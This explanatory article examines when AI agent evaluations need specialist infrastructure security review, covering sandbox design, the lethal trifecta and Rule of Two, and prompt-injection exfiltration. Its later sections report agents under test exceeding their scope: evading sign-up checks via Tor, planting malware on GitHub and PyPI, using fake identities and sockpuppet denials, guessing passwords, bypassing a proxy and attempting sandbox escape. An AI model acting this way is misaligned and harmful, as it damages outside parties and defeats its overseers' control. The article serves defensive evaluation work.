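# When an AI agent needs specialist platform security review before it is tested

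## What changes when a model can act, and what a platform security review checks

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Model developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests, often before a model's public release. The tests run on computers, networks, cloud accounts and internal services that other people may be using at the same time. In a platform security review, before a test starts, infrastructure security specialists check the machines, network routes, accounts and shared services it will use. They will have little to check if the model only answers multiple-choice questions, but may have a great deal if it can run commands on a computer all night. Organisations disagree about where between these cases the review becomes necessary.

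### One request, with and without tools

Suppose a test includes a question about freeing up disk space. The harness, the program that runs the test and records the results, sends the question to a text-only model, whose only output is text for a person or a grading program to read. The model answers with a command that would erase the whole disk. The grader marks the answer wrong, and no disk is erased unless somebody runs the command.

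The same task can affect a real system when it is given to an agent, a language model placed in a program that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to it. The model still only generates text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the mechanism in the *Custom Tools* guide for Inspect, its open-source testing framework. The model generates a structured request containing a function's parameters, and Inspect then calls the function and returns the result. In the guide's simplest example, the function adds two numbers. In another, the model supplies the name of a directory and Inspect runs the standard command that lists its files. If the disk-erasing command took the place of the file listing, the mistake would be only text until Inspect executed the request, and then the files would be gone whether or not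 anyone had read the transcript.

When a model can act, a person no longer has to carry out what it suggests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners abroad, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for humans to use or act on, from agentic AI, which can plan and take actions without human intervention.

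The agent also gets more than one try. By default, Inspect passes certain failures back to the model, such as a denied permission or a command that timed out, so that it can try a different command or read a different file. This is sensible because one typo shouldn't end a test of skill, but it also means that an agent blocked from one action can look for a way around the barrier.

It also matters where the harness executes a request. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's actions can affect, but some of those actions can happen outside it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it sends through the sandbox interface runs in the isolated environment. Inspect's web-search tool does not use the sandbox at all, so an agent whose shell commands run in a sandbox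 can still search the web after the sandbox's network is cut off.

There is a security reason to keep the harness outside the sandbox. The AI Security Institute explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that Inspect sends commands into the sandbox from outside, so that everything inside starts with an explicit instruction from Inspect. The institute also acknowledges that a sandboxed agent could in future use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own code.

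### The capabilities at issue

An "agent" can be anything from a model with a calculator to one with an administrator's account, so it helps to identify which capabilities might call for a review.

- Shell access lets an agent issue commands to an operating system, as an administrator does at a terminal.
- Code execution means that the harness runs programs the model has written, usually in Python. It overlaps heavily with shell access, because a Python program can normally start other programs. The AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools* guide also describes a version that runs on the model provider's servers, in which case the machines at risk belong to somebody else.
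- Browsing ranges from a search tool that returns summaries to control of a full desktop, with mouse, keyboard and the Firefox browser. The second kind can fill in forms and press buttons.
- Package installation means fetching ready-made software, either from a public registry or from a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that test machines need not contact public registries.
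- Cloud access lets an agent use rented computing services, for instance to read stored files or start new machines.
- Several agents may work on one task together, or run separately on the same infrastructure. Some systems can also create sub-agents to carry out parts of a job, as TechInformed, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the Australian guidance.
- An unattended run is one that nobody watches or approves step by step. Inspect's shell tool has a setting that encourages the model to start long jobs in the background and check on them later, and those jobs keep running between its requests.

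These capabilities combine, so an agent with a shell and an open network connection can usually install packages even if its designer never gave it a tool for that.

### Boundaries, credentials and injected instructions

One of the two common kinds of sandbox, the container, is an isolated process environment that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. The other, the virtual machine, is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a further layer of software separates it from the host. Docker, which makes container software, gives this difference in its documentation, *Isolation layers*, as the reason it puts each coding agent in a small virtual machine. *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a similar arrangement for one of the company's desktop products. The virtual machine has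 its own kernel, file system and list of running processes, and the agent inside can see only the folders mounted for it.

A test plan that promises "a container" doesn't settle much about security, because containers can run with very different restrictions. Course slides from UT Austin show two ways to start one. The first gives the container access to the host's entire file system and Docker's control channel. The second removes network access, makes the container's own files read-only, strips special privileges, and limits it to one gigabyte of memory and 128 processes.

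Egress is network traffic leaving the test environment. Blocking it limits what an agent can do to outside systems and what data it can leak. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any isolation method that permits egress can still leak data the agent can read. Traffic can also leave by an indirect route, which is a path to the internet or to internal systems through a service the agent is allowed to use. A package mirror could provide one.

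A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given user or service. An agent that finds a researcher's cloud key can do whatever the key permits, and the cloud service may be unable to tell the agent from the researcher. The most dependable precaution is to keep all credentials out of the sandbox. As Anthropic points out, this works whether the trouble comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

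Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that the problem will ever be fully solved. Its paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, which can be reliably prevented because software can keep data and commands apart. A language model has no inherent way to separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. If the NCSC is right, training a model to resist injected instructions reduces the danger without removing it, and the limits of the environment have to hold when the training fails.

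### What the reviewers examine

Reviewers usually start with the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. They check whether its software has current security fixes and what it shares with the sandbox. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to support the features it needs, but leaves security updates to the operator. By default, Inspect blocks containers from writing to the host's directories, because an agent with that access could rewrite a configuration file and give later runs more privileges. The AI Security Institute cautions that this protection covers only shared directories. A container with special privileges, or with access to Docker's control channel, can still reach the host.

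A small configuration change can remove a test's network restrictions. When a test author supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. A custom Docker Compose configuration replaces the generated one, including the line that switched the network off, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. A researcher who writes such a file only to set a memory limit can accidentally give the agent internet access. The test would still run and produce scores, so the researcher might never notice.

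Reviewers next examine accounts and shared services, asking which credentials the test uses, what each one permits, and which internal systems accept connections from the test machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the kind of hardening this can involve. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, required internal services to verify one another's identity, and retired some shared services.

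Reviewers also need to establish what the logs will capture and how to stop a run. July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts, records of actions and their outcomes, and a means of interrupting or halting an agent. Isolation can interfere with live monitoring. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around its desktop agent also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Stopping a run can also be difficult. The UT Austin slides list, among the dangers of untrusted code, a program that starts a background process and leaves it running after the job has ended.

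A platform security review doesn't require judging whether the model's answers are correct. In one exercise, for example, engineers at the AI Security Institute tested a staging copy of their own research platform. They assumed that an attacker already had a researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine and would try to gain wider permissions from there. The quality of anyone's evaluation questions had no bearing on the result.

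Reviewing a test's design is a separate job from reviewing the platform it runs on. The reviewer checks whether the task measures what its author intends, whether the scoring is fair, and whether the instructions state the scope, meaning the targets, actions and network areas the test permits. In practice the two jobs overlap. Anthropic asks outside partners who run cybersecurity tests to complete "pre-engagement validation". Part of this is platform work, in which the model under test probes the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision. The other part is a check that the challenge can be solved, which looks like pure test design. Anthropic includes it because agents that face a broken or impossible task often look for other ways to finish, some of which are outside the scope.

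The review has no settled name. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* files the subject under "Isolate" and describes it as matching containment to the risk of the work. The institute's sandboxing toolkit supports case-by-case decisions between senior responsible owners and technical leads, but neither title implies a background in infrastructure security. The more important word is "specialist", which means someone who did not write the test and has expertise in the systems it runs on. A specialist is more likely to ask what else the machines would allow, whereas the test's author tends to check that it does what it is supposed to do.

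### Why tests differ from ordinary use

Testers often know less about a model's behaviour than a company that later deploys it as an agent for customers, because the company can usually draw on earlier tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that safety testing comes before release precisely because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Reviewers may therefore have to approve a sandbox before the test has measured how well the agent can escape from one.

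Testers also frequently reduce a model's safeguards by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, because a filter that refuses every hacking request would hide what the underlying model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) calls its cybersecurity testing conditions "deliberately permissive", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic accepts this reasoning but adds that testing without safeguards is safe only with appropriate containment. The test environment then has to prevent harm that the filters would otherwise help prevent.

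Repetition also increases the risk. Anthropic notes that evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and that these tests favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a one in a thousand chance of leaving its permitted scope on each run, and that the runs are independent. Over 3,000 runs, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real runs are probably not independent, since the same misconfiguration may affect all of them, which makes a check before the first run even more valuable.

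After agents under test acted against real outside systems in summer 2026, Anthropic concluded that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment with nothing sensitive in it. Evaluators can use dedicated machines that hold no customer data, and the targets may be fictional. These conditions once seemed a strong argument for light checks.

A multiple-choice quiz seems to need less scrutiny than an attack on a practice network. Anthropic says of its coding agent, "Not every deployment needs maximum security". People disagree about which feature of the agent, model or test should trigger a stricter review. An organisation could go by the tools, so that shell access or an internet connection requires specialist review whichever model is using them. It could go by the model, so that an unreleased system with its safeguards off gets a review even when its tools look modest.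 Or it could give every test the same strong protection instead of sorting them. The choice matters most for tests that fall between the quiz and the network attack, such as those of a browsing agent that is only supposed to read, or a coding agent whose one outside connection is a package mirror.

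## The view that an agent's tools should set the level of review

An organisation that sets the level of review by an agent's tools lists what each agent will be able to read, change and contact, and brings in infrastructure specialists if the list includes anything worth protecting. Suppose a team plans two tests of the same unreleased model. The first gives the model a calculator, and the second gives it a shell, an internet connection and a key to the team's cloud account. On this view, only the second test needs a specialist, and the team can decide that without assessing how skilled or well-behaved the model is.

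The team knows in advance which tools the agent will have, but may not yet know how skilled the model is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so good conduct in an earlier test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in the next one.

Reviewers can also check the list themselves by opening a session in the sandbox and trying to reach an outside address, or by looking up what the cloud key permits. A claim that the model would never misuse the key is much harder to check.

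Limits on access also work regardless of what the model is trying to do. If the isolation works, an agent without the cloud key cannot delete the team's stored files. Anthropic describes the engineering problem as how to cap the "blast radius", the most harm an agent could do, and gives control over the agent's environment as one way to do so.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate goes further and states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". This seems too strong if taken literally, because two models with the same cloud key may differ greatly in how likely they are to misuse it. But access limits how much damage an agent can do, and that limit is arguably what matters most when a team decides whether a specialist should review the platform first.

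### The AI Security Institute's three axes

The AI Security Institute wrote a sandboxing protocol to accompany its Inspect toolkit, to help evaluators work out how much isolation a test needs. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox, or compromising it.
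- Network isolation controls what the model can reach over a network, including the internet.

Rating the axes separately is useful because a test can be demanding on one and harmless on another. A model that solves programming puzzles has to run code but may not need a network, while a research agent with a search tool needs the internet but may never run code. If a form rated both tests "medium", a reviewer wouldn't know whether to start with the host or the network.

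The AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect shows how widely settings can vary along a single axis. The "local" option has no sandbox, so the agent's commands run on the tester's machine with the tester's permissions. Docker containers put a boundary around those commands, and for high-risk evaluations the institute offers virtual machines through a plugin for Proxmox. For network access, a test author can cut a container off completely, let several containers communicate only with one another, or leave outbound internet access open. The second setup suits a practice attack in which the agent works from one machine and targets another.

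The AI Security Institute's axes describe the protection around an agent, and the choice of settings depends on more than the agent's tools. The institute also advises a more secure sandbox for a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, turns similar choices into named settings on its test platform, Hawk. A task can run at a "standard" or "strict" level. A test author who chooses "strict" can add exceptions one at a time, such as particular internet hosts, a graphics processor, or web search that runs on the model provider's servers. The author can allow access to the whole internet, but must do so explicitly. Otherwise, METR requires the exact name of each host and refuses patterns that would admit every address under a domain. It also keeps the credentials for calling the model outside the agent's environment.

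A reviewer can read such a configuration quickly, because every departure from the strict setting has its own entry. An organisation could even require specialist review for any test with an exception and let strict tasks without exceptions go ahead. That rule would probably send too many tests to review, since a graphics processor and an open internet connection raise very different problems, but the organisation could adjust it for each kind of exception.

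### What government frameworks ask for

A list of tools gets long and goes out of date. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that several competing search products do the same job, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can let an agent both read other people's proposed changes and submit code of its own. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency, therefore starts from what an agent can do. It names 13 capabilities in three groups:

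- Cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating work to other agents, and choosing between tools.
- Interaction capabilities are conversation, handling images or sound, official communication, business transactions, internet search, control of a computer's screen and mouse, and the use of other programmatic interfaces, including cloud services.
- Operational capabilities are executing code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

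A risk register lists the risks of each capability. The team scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and must address those that reach the organisation's thresholds on both. Khoo and colleagues sort the controls for these risks into three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls, such as logging all model inputs and outputs, without changes. It should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, such as human approval before high-impact actions. Level 2 controls are best practice for high-risk systems.

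Internet search, for example, brings the risk of prompt injection from a malicious website. The recommended controls are a filter for injected instructions, a step that neutralises web content before it enters the prompt, and a structured search interface instead of software that copies whole pages.

Khoo and colleagues try the method on two imaginary agents. "Researcher" searches the web and writes reports. Of the 38 risks that apply to it, 10 pass the thresholds, and these require 17 controls. "Vibe Coder" builds web applications and puts them on a staging server, where users can try them before release. Of the 48 risks that apply to it, 25 pass. One would expect Vibe Coder to have more risks, but the comparison is imperfect. Its imaginary owner uses a lower likelihood threshold, three instead of four, which lets more risks through. The published register also has only 46 entries, fewer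 than the 48 risks in the example. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

The framework deliberately makes little use of specialists. Developers declare their system's capabilities on a simple form, and a central governance team validates and audits the declarations. Khoo and colleagues at GovTech Singapore prefer this approach partly because laypeople find it intuitive, and they consider formal threat modelling too complex for developers with no security training. They did receive feedback on the framework from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. For a busy test programme, a form like this seems useful for separating the obviously simple tests from the rest. It is less suited to checking whether an apparently closed network really is closed, because the developer filling it in may not know.

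Six agencies in five countries back the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The guidance has no comparable checklist of capabilities. The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies focus on privileges, meaning which data, tools and systems an agent can use and under whose identity. They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman adds in its summary that organisations should build in security controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks before moving on to others.

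Evaluators can't follow all of this advice, because testing whether a model can break into a computer is not a low-risk task, and they wouldn't learn much by replacing it with one. They can still follow the advice on access. One scenario in the guidance shows why a list of separate tools may mislead them. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when the agent is first installed. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that seems low-risk when considered alone, and inherits all the agent's privileges, including the power to approve payments.

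Other public guidance takes a similar approach but gives no threshold for review. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, reports that Singapore's national framework asks organisations to limit either the tools and systems available to an agent or what they use it for. The Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is more general. Khoo and colleagues find its principles clear but note that it does not examine specific technical measures.

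### Why combinations matter more than single tools

GovTech's scoring method assesses each risk separately. Khoo and colleagues recognise that some risks come from two or more capabilities interacting, but count these among the residual risks, which may remain after the controls are in place. In two short rules from 2025, the interaction between capabilities is the main problem.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data. Untrusted content is any text or image under an attacker's control that could reach the model. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the private data and sending it out. Willison advises people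 who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

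If a task needs all three without a fresh session, in which the model starts without the earlier text, Meta does not allow the agent to work autonomously. The agent needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

Unlike the trifecta, Meta's rule covers agents that can change state, which means altering something such as a database or a setting, even if they cannot send information out. For example, an agent might read bug reports from the public and be able to delete records in an internal database, but have no outside connection. It would lack the third part of the trifecta because it could not send data out. It would still have all three of Meta's properties, since a malicious bug report could cause it to wipe the database. Meta's rule is therefore safer for a test on shared infrastructure, where destroyed data may matter as much as stolen data.

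Both rules flag an agent that reads public web pages, has access to a private file and can send a request. An attacker hides instructions on one of the pages for the agent to open the file and add its contents to the end of a web address. The agent requests that address, which belongs to the attacker, and the attacker reads the contents in the server's log. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the test machine. Willison points out that loading an image, or giving a user a link to click, can send data out in the same way.

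The table shows how the agent fits each rule and how a tester might remove one of the ingredients.

| What the agent can do | Part of the lethal trifecta | Property in the Rule of Two | A way to remove it from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public web pages | Exposure to untrusted content | A | Supply saved pages that the team has checked |
| Read a private file | Access to private data | B | Use a dummy file with invented contents |
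| Send a request | External communication | C | Have a person approve each request |

In a test, the dummy file will often be the easiest choice, because few tests need a real secret. If this one does, Meta's alternative is to change the agent's access partway through. The agent would first browse without the file. The harness would then permanently cut off outside communication before providing the file. A malicious page might still spoil the agent's answer, but the agent could not send the file to anyone.

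If the tester changes nothing, Willison advises against building this agent, whereas Meta would permit it under supervision. An unsupervised overnight run would fail Meta's rule too, unless the team had another reliable way to check the agent's actions. Meta concedes that background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, are hard to fit within the rule.

A filter that looks for malicious instructions doesn't make the agent safe either. Vendors often claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, which Willison regards as a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the message. If each of 20 versions had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

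Willison's or Meta's guidance could easily be used to decide when to call in a platform specialist, though neither was written for that purpose. A reviewer could ask three questions about each agent and require specialist review if all three answers were yes. This would exempt many agents whose tool lists look alarming, such as one with a shell in a sealed container that holds only public data.

### Where the list of tools goes wrong

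The three questions help only if they are answered accurately, and a tool's name may not show what it can reach. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied the whole trifecta. It could read public reports that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing the private material. A form that recorded the connector only as "GitHub" would not show these three capabilities.

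The sandbox's network setting can be similarly misleading. The AI Security Institute warns that it doesn't restrict custom tools that run outside the container. Suppose a researcher writes a tool called "look up manual" that fetches whatever address the agent supplies. The researcher can truthfully write in the test plan that the container has no network, but the agent can still read any public website and send data to it by including the data in the address.

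A package mirror can also give an agent an indirect route out. Beardslee's *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream* describes an OpenAI test in which a model began its escape through a weakness in a package mirror.

An agent may be able to get around a block that testers have put in place. In one experiment, the AI Security Institute placed a proxy, a server that relays traffic, between a sandboxed agent and outside services to hide the institute's addresses. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected to the services directly and read their security certificates, which contained the institute's domain name. The plan for that sandbox would have shown a proxy and dummy keys, and both were in place. A reviewer would have had to try a direct connection to discover that the agent could bypass the proxy.

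The trifecta and the Rule of Two also don't cover an agent that oversteps with no attacker involved, because both concern an agent that somebody else has tricked. In the incident that the AI Security Institute detected on 28 July 2026, an agent under test submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. According to IT Brief UK, the institute explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective in ways its operators had not intended, including deception and social engineering.

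A hacking test with open internet access but no private data or sensitive systems within reach has Meta's properties A and C but not B. It therefore satisfies the Rule of Two, and it lacks the private data needed for the trifecta. The agent could still attack a stranger's website. Both rules are mainly meant to protect the agent's user and the organisation that runs it, but an evaluator also has to consider outsiders who never agreed to take part. Meta acknowledges part of this limit, saying that its rule is not sufficient against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the older principle of giving each agent the least access it needs.

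An agent can also cause damage while using only the access it was meant to have. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The AI Security Institute says accidental damage to infrastructure is the main current concern behind its sandboxing toolkit. Counting how many of the conditions for data theft an agent's tools meet would miss much of this risk.

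### How defenders of the view can reply

People who favour sorting by access can fairly say that these are failures of particular lists and rules. The agent in the July incident could reach a real software project because it had open internet access, which its operators knew beforehand. A trigger that sent every test with unrestricted outbound access to a specialist would have flagged this one. The institute's response fits this reading, since IT Brief UK reports that the institute is tightening how it grants internet access. It is less certain that a review would have prevented the incident, because the institute had opened the network on purpose and a reviewer might have accepted its reasons.

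Recording what each tool can reach, instead of what it is called, addresses the problem of misleading labels. For every tool, the test's author would state which machine runs it, what that machine can contact and whose credentials it uses. The "look up manual" tool would then be listed as an internet connection. METR's separate permission for web search on a provider's servers is similar, because it adds to the configuration a route that the sandbox's network settings would not show. A team can also let the model probe the sandbox under supervision before the test, as Anthropic does with outside partners.

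This is a good reply, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made the view attractive. Tracing every route through proxies, mirrors and the harness's own code is a large part of a platform security review. The teams that can't do this reliably are the ones that most need the review, and they might write "no network" on the form and skip it. Sorting by tools therefore seems most reliable for deciding which tests can go ahead without review. These include tests of a text-only model, or of an agent whose few tools run in a standard configuration that specialists have already checked. For any other agent, the list of tools gives the reviewer a starting point.

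An agent's reach depends partly on its skill, so two agents with identical tools may need different levels of review. This is a harder problem for the view. A model can escape through a flaw in a package mirror only if it can find and exploit it. The AI Security Institute advises testers not to rely on an account without administrator rights to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may obtain those rights inside its container. The same account might contain a weaker model. Anthropic emphasizes controlling the environment but also calls model capability an important factor. In April 2026 it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release.

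## The views that start from the model, or give every test the same protection

If two agents with identical tools can need different levels of review, an organisation might start from the model rather than the tools. An agent with a shell and an internet connection could then get a light check if it uses an older model, and a specialist review if it uses an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A platform that specialists had approved for last year's model would also need another specialist review when a stronger model arrived, even if its settings had not changed.

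Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cybersecurity tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and to verify this before each evaluation. The rule doesn't apply to customers who use a released model with its safeguards on, whatever tools they give it.

A model can raise the risk by being better at exploiting a gap in the environment or by being more inclined to try. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about inclination, although people who favour this view usually talk about capability.

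### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute compared a new cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks, with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges, using virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. Each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

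Agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Mythos 5 and OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*, Sol registered accounts with outside domain-name and tunnelling services and briefly hosted attack code on a public server.

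Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target got its software from GitHub, searched there, and chose a project unrelated to the test. It used the Tor anonymity network to bypass GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, and proposed a code change containing malware.

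The agent also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report, according to Willison's (2026) account of the institute's technical report. When an outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second fake account to claim that someone else had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It had planned to post this a few minutes after its denial so that it would look like independent feedback. The project never accepted the change.

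No agent escaped from its sandbox, and none needed to because they had open internet access. The AI Security Institute saw no attempt to break out or to attack its own systems, though Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of eight other runs. The institute's security team noticed the incident on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close because only a person's vigilance had stopped the agent.

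The test was partly to blame. Some prompts wrongly prohibited the network needed for the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it received such a prompt. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. But in some runs, an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

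The AI Security Institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is good evidence for the model-based view, because the access had stayed the same while the models had changed. A trigger based on tools would also have flagged the test when weaker models were running it, and an approval from that time might still have been in force.

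The differences between the models support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined runs. Even if they took such actions in 5 percent of runs on average, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 44 runs. Some models may also have received more of the faulty prompts than others.

### Comparing models that have the same access

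A better way to compare models is to run several of them through the same scenario many times. Anthropic did this for an assessment in September 2026, after its models had broken into real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In the incident that worried it most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

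For the reruns, Anthropic built a simulated internet and gave the model a capture-the-flag task, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The only solution was outside the stated scope. An automated auditor built the surrounding environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic then counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

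A second scenario used tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table gives the rates for both scenarios.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture-the-flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
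| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The auditor responds to each model, so the conditions weren't quite identical, but a range from 12 to 82 percent seems too wide for that difference to explain. The model matters a great deal even when its access doesn't change.

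Deciding which models should trigger a review is harder. Sonnet 4.6 looks fairly restrained on the capture-the-flag task but has the worst record on the sandbox tasks, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to escape. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable model in one set of comparisons, never tried to escape. A rule that sends the most capable models to review therefore guards mainly against what they could do if they tried, and won't reliably identify the models that will try.

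A model's name may not be enough either. Anthropic's third scenario was a simplified version of the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38 percent of runs. A form that listed both the production model and the variant as "Opus 4.8" would have put them in the same category.

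These percentages don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in a normal test, because the auditor was actively looking for bad behavior and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks arise in practice. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag scenario, it had also correctly described its situation as fake in some way. In about three quarters of such runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people it met were bots or actors.

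The PyPI incident makes it doubtful that the model would have behaved better with real people, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic replayed that transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

### The same model with different instructions

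An evaluator who switches off a model's safeguards may remove the product's system prompt as well as a filter. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user request, and it may tell an agent to stay within bounds. The product's harness can also differ from the one used in tests.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test involved in the incident. Using a production harness and system prompt, instead of the shorter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models, could cut that rate by more than 99 percent.

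OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "could fall" may describe the best result rather than the usual one. OpenAI describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so it isn't clear which caused most of the reduction. Even a true hundredfold reduction may leave a lot to contain. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10 percent of runs without the production setup, they would still do so in about one run in 1,000 with it, or five times in a programme of 5,000 runs.

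A simple instruction can have a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company because the company's name nearly matched that of the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed key moments from that run, the model accessed the company's site in about 69 percent of cases, often only to read from it. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real but had wrongly inferred that it had permission.

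So testers can keep some safeguards without spoiling the measurement, since telling a model to stay inside the practice network needn't hide how well it can hack. Anthropic now asks its partners to state the limits in every prompt, and to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. A review form should therefore split "safeguards off" into at least two questions, one about filters and one about instructions. Neither answer would justify leaving a network open, because Mythos 5 attacked routes its instructions had ruled out.

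### Starting every test from strong isolation

An organisation that sorts tests by tools or by model has to put each one in the right category. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, and the evaluations were meant to work that way, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anyone sorting by tools would have wrongly recorded these tests as offline.

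Anthropic then had trouble finding all the affected runs. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of other connected runs that included the fourth incident. It eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If a developer can't easily tell afterwards which of its tests had internet access, there is some reason to doubt a form filled in beforehand.

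The task can also be misleading about risk. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training tried to break into an internal package server because it couldn't reach the files linked from its spreadsheet, though most people would rate a spreadsheet exercise as low-risk.

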